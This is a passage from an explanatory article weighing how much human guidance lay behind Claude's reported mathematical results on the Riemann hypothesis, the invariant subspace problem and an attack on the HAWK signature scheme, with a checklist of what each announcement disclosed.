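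Without a paper, there is no obvious place to credit earlier mathematicians. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres's summary of his comments. Many people may therefore deserve credit.

News reports divide the credit differently. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) gives the employee the main credit and presents Claude as help. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, writes that Alpöge gave more of the credit to the model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' summary of his own account, Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, but MoveTheNeedle.news doesn't specify whose ideas they were. If they were Alpöge's, he had supplied the proof's main plan before Claude made its crucial late suggestion.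 If Claude came up with them, his part was closer to that of a supervisor with good judgement.

Anthropic had disclosed more about a lesser result on the same problem. In August, it announced that a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude raised the known lower bound on the proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. A short statement adds that Jarred Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", and that Ralph Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result. The accounts of the full proof contain nothing as clear, though a similar statement would take only two or three sentences.

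A fair sentence about the November proof would be "Claude made a crucial suggestion in a search that a number theorist guided for months." The claim "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" overstates Claude's role because it leaves out the guidance that Alpöge himself describes.

### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space and preserves addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space, such as a line through the origin, whose points all stay inside it when the operator moves them. For example, a rule that doubles every horizontal distance and triples every vertical one keeps the points of the horizontal axis on that axis.

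With complex numbers, every operator on a finite-dimensional space maps at least one line into itself. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked a similar question about Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions: does every operator that stretches distances by a limited amount have a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space? A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself, and closed if it contains the limits of its own sequences. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

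*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that, according to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research version of Claude obtained the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing, according to the same note. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Anthropic did not give the model's exact name.

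The paper is unusually precise about its main source. On November 5, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. OpenAI's result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay in place under the given operator and every operator that commutes with it (two operators commute if the order in which they are applied makes no difference). Ruling these out was an easier target, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces can still have ordinary invariant ones.

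Both constructions build an operator out of finite blocks. OpenAI separated the blocks with projections, operators that flatten the whole space onto a part of it, which commute with the main operator. When a projection commutes with an operator, the part it projects onto is an invariant subspace, which Claude had to avoid. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small changes. Readers can see both what Claude took from OpenAI and what it added.

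The accounts of the paper describe what people did after November 14 but not before, so readers can't tell who chose the source. Claude may have found OpenAI's construction in its own literature search, or a researcher may have pasted it into a prompt and suggested adapting it.

The August paper also names Claude as its author, and it credits Sumner with guiding the work, so Claude's name on this paper doesn't show whether a person guided it.

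The formal proof is easier to assess. Anthropic published it with a list of the ways it differs from the paper. For example, the Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit to build the operator, and one estimate contains a factor of two that the paper lacks. Anthropic also acknowledges that no program checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, so people have to compare them.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked the main statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert space and closed subspaces. The audit also rebuilt the proof and ran three checkers on it. The code has only 3,753 lines, compared with 17 million for the Riemann hypothesis. Within days, an outside mathematician, Cătălin Badea, had published a written explanation of the construction, whereas nobody seems able to explain the Riemann hypothesis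 proof yet.

The disclosures support the claim "An internal version of Claude found the counterexample after reading a related construction by OpenAI, and added a new way of linking the blocks," but not the claim "Claude solved the problem without mathematical help from people." The second claim may well be true, but the accounts do not rule out that someone gave Claude a decisive hint before November 14.

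### The completed checklist

The HAWK column covers Anthropic's announcement but not its separate technical paper. The other two columns draw mainly on published accounts of Alpöge's note and Claude's paper. "Not found" means an item is missing from these sources. The developer may have disclosed it elsewhere.

| Item | HAWK | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Result and checking | Given: working attack code | Given: formal proof and several checkers (Lean community) | Given: formal proof and its differences from the paper (Matemáticas y sus fronteras) |
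| 2. Choice of problem | Partly: a candidate in a public competition; no list of schemes tried | Partly: an interest of Alpöge's since student days (MoveTheNeedle.news) | Not found |
| 3. Model | Partly: name, but no settings | Partly: "Claude", with no version (Maier) | Partly: internal version, with no exact name (Antipov) |
| 4. Prompts | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 5. Harness and tools | Partly: tools and type of harness; no number of agents or stopping rule | Not found | Not found |
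| 6. Human guidance | Partly: kinds of advice, but no messages | Partly: general description (MoveTheNeedle.news) | Partly: only what followed the proof (Matemáticas y sus fronteras) |
| 7. Chain of thought and first outputs | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 8. Failed attempts | Not found | Partly: one earlier failure (Anthropic) | Not found |
| 9. Time and cost | Given: about 60 hours and $100,000 | Partly: months of work; no cost (Torres) | Partly: two dates; no start date or cost (Matemáticas y sus fronteras) |
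| 10. Earlier work | Partly: the theorem it built on; no record of the search | Not found | Partly: OpenAI's construction; no record of the search (Matemáticas y sus fronteras) |
| 11. Writing and responsibility | Partly: Anthropic's own paper; no account of who wrote it | Partly: Alpöge released it; no readable version (Romero) | Partly: Claude as author and staff as checkers; nobody named as responsible (Matemáticas y sus fronteras) |
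| 12. Publication record | Partly: paper, code and a dated correction; no list of omissions | Partly: public code, but no paper (Maier) | Partly: public paper and code, with journal review pending (Go Check Yourself) |

### How to treat a missing item

One way to judge a gap is to imagine the least flattering plausible answer and ask whether the claim about the model would still hold. If the missing prompt for the invariant subspace problem had been "Take OpenAI's construction and link copies of the same block," the central idea would have come from a person, so the claim of autonomy can't be settled without the prompt. If the missing cost had been $5 million, that would matter a great deal to a university hoping to do similar work, but Claude would still have found the proof.

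Missing prompts can matter more in one case than in another. The HAWK prompts are missing too, but the operator was not a lattice expert, and Anthropic has described the kind of advice given. The operator could still have passed on a decisive hint from somebody else, but such a hint is less likely than it would be if an expert had typed the prompts. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert, Alpöge, did type them, and he has said so. He therefore had a share in the result, but without the prompts readers can't tell how large it was.

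Failed attempts have little bearing on who found a particular proof, but they matter for forecasts. If Anthropic attacked only HAWK and succeeded, other signature schemes are at greater risk than if it attacked 50 schemes and succeeded only against HAWK.

The exact model version usually matters more for forecasting than for assigning credit. The Riemann hypothesis work may be an exception because it took months. If Alpöge switched to a stronger version of Claude partway through, the late suggestion may reflect that version's ability, while most of the guidance went to a weaker one.

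A full transcript would fill several gaps, but developers may not be able to supply everything. Anthropic published an annotated record of one agent's work, apparently from the August project on the zeta function. It omits the model's private reasoning and gives only the length of each silent interval. Claude wrote the annotations afterwards. Such a record can still show when an idea first appeared in the agent's files or messages.

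Lack of time was probably not the obstacle for two of these announcements. Anthropic shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June, more than a month before publication, and released the invariant subspace proof 18 days after obtaining it. The timing of the Riemann announcement is less clear. According to Torres, Alpöge wrote that it was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, without saying what the constraint was.

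"How autonomous was the model?" invites another adverb. It is better to ask for a particular message, date or number:

- **HAWK:** What had the operator typed before the second agent made the idea work, and how many other schemes had Anthropic tried by then?
- **Riemann hypothesis:** Who proposed the two ideas that Alpöge wanted to combine, and what was the last message to Claude before its crucial suggestion?
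- **Invariant subspace problem:** When did the work begin, and did Claude or a person choose to consult OpenAI's construction on November 5?

The last answer could change the proof's label on Google DeepMind's scale. If Claude found the construction on its own and nobody suggested how to adapt it, the label would be A (essentially autonomous). If a researcher supplied both the construction and the idea of linking the blocks, C (collaboration) would fit better.
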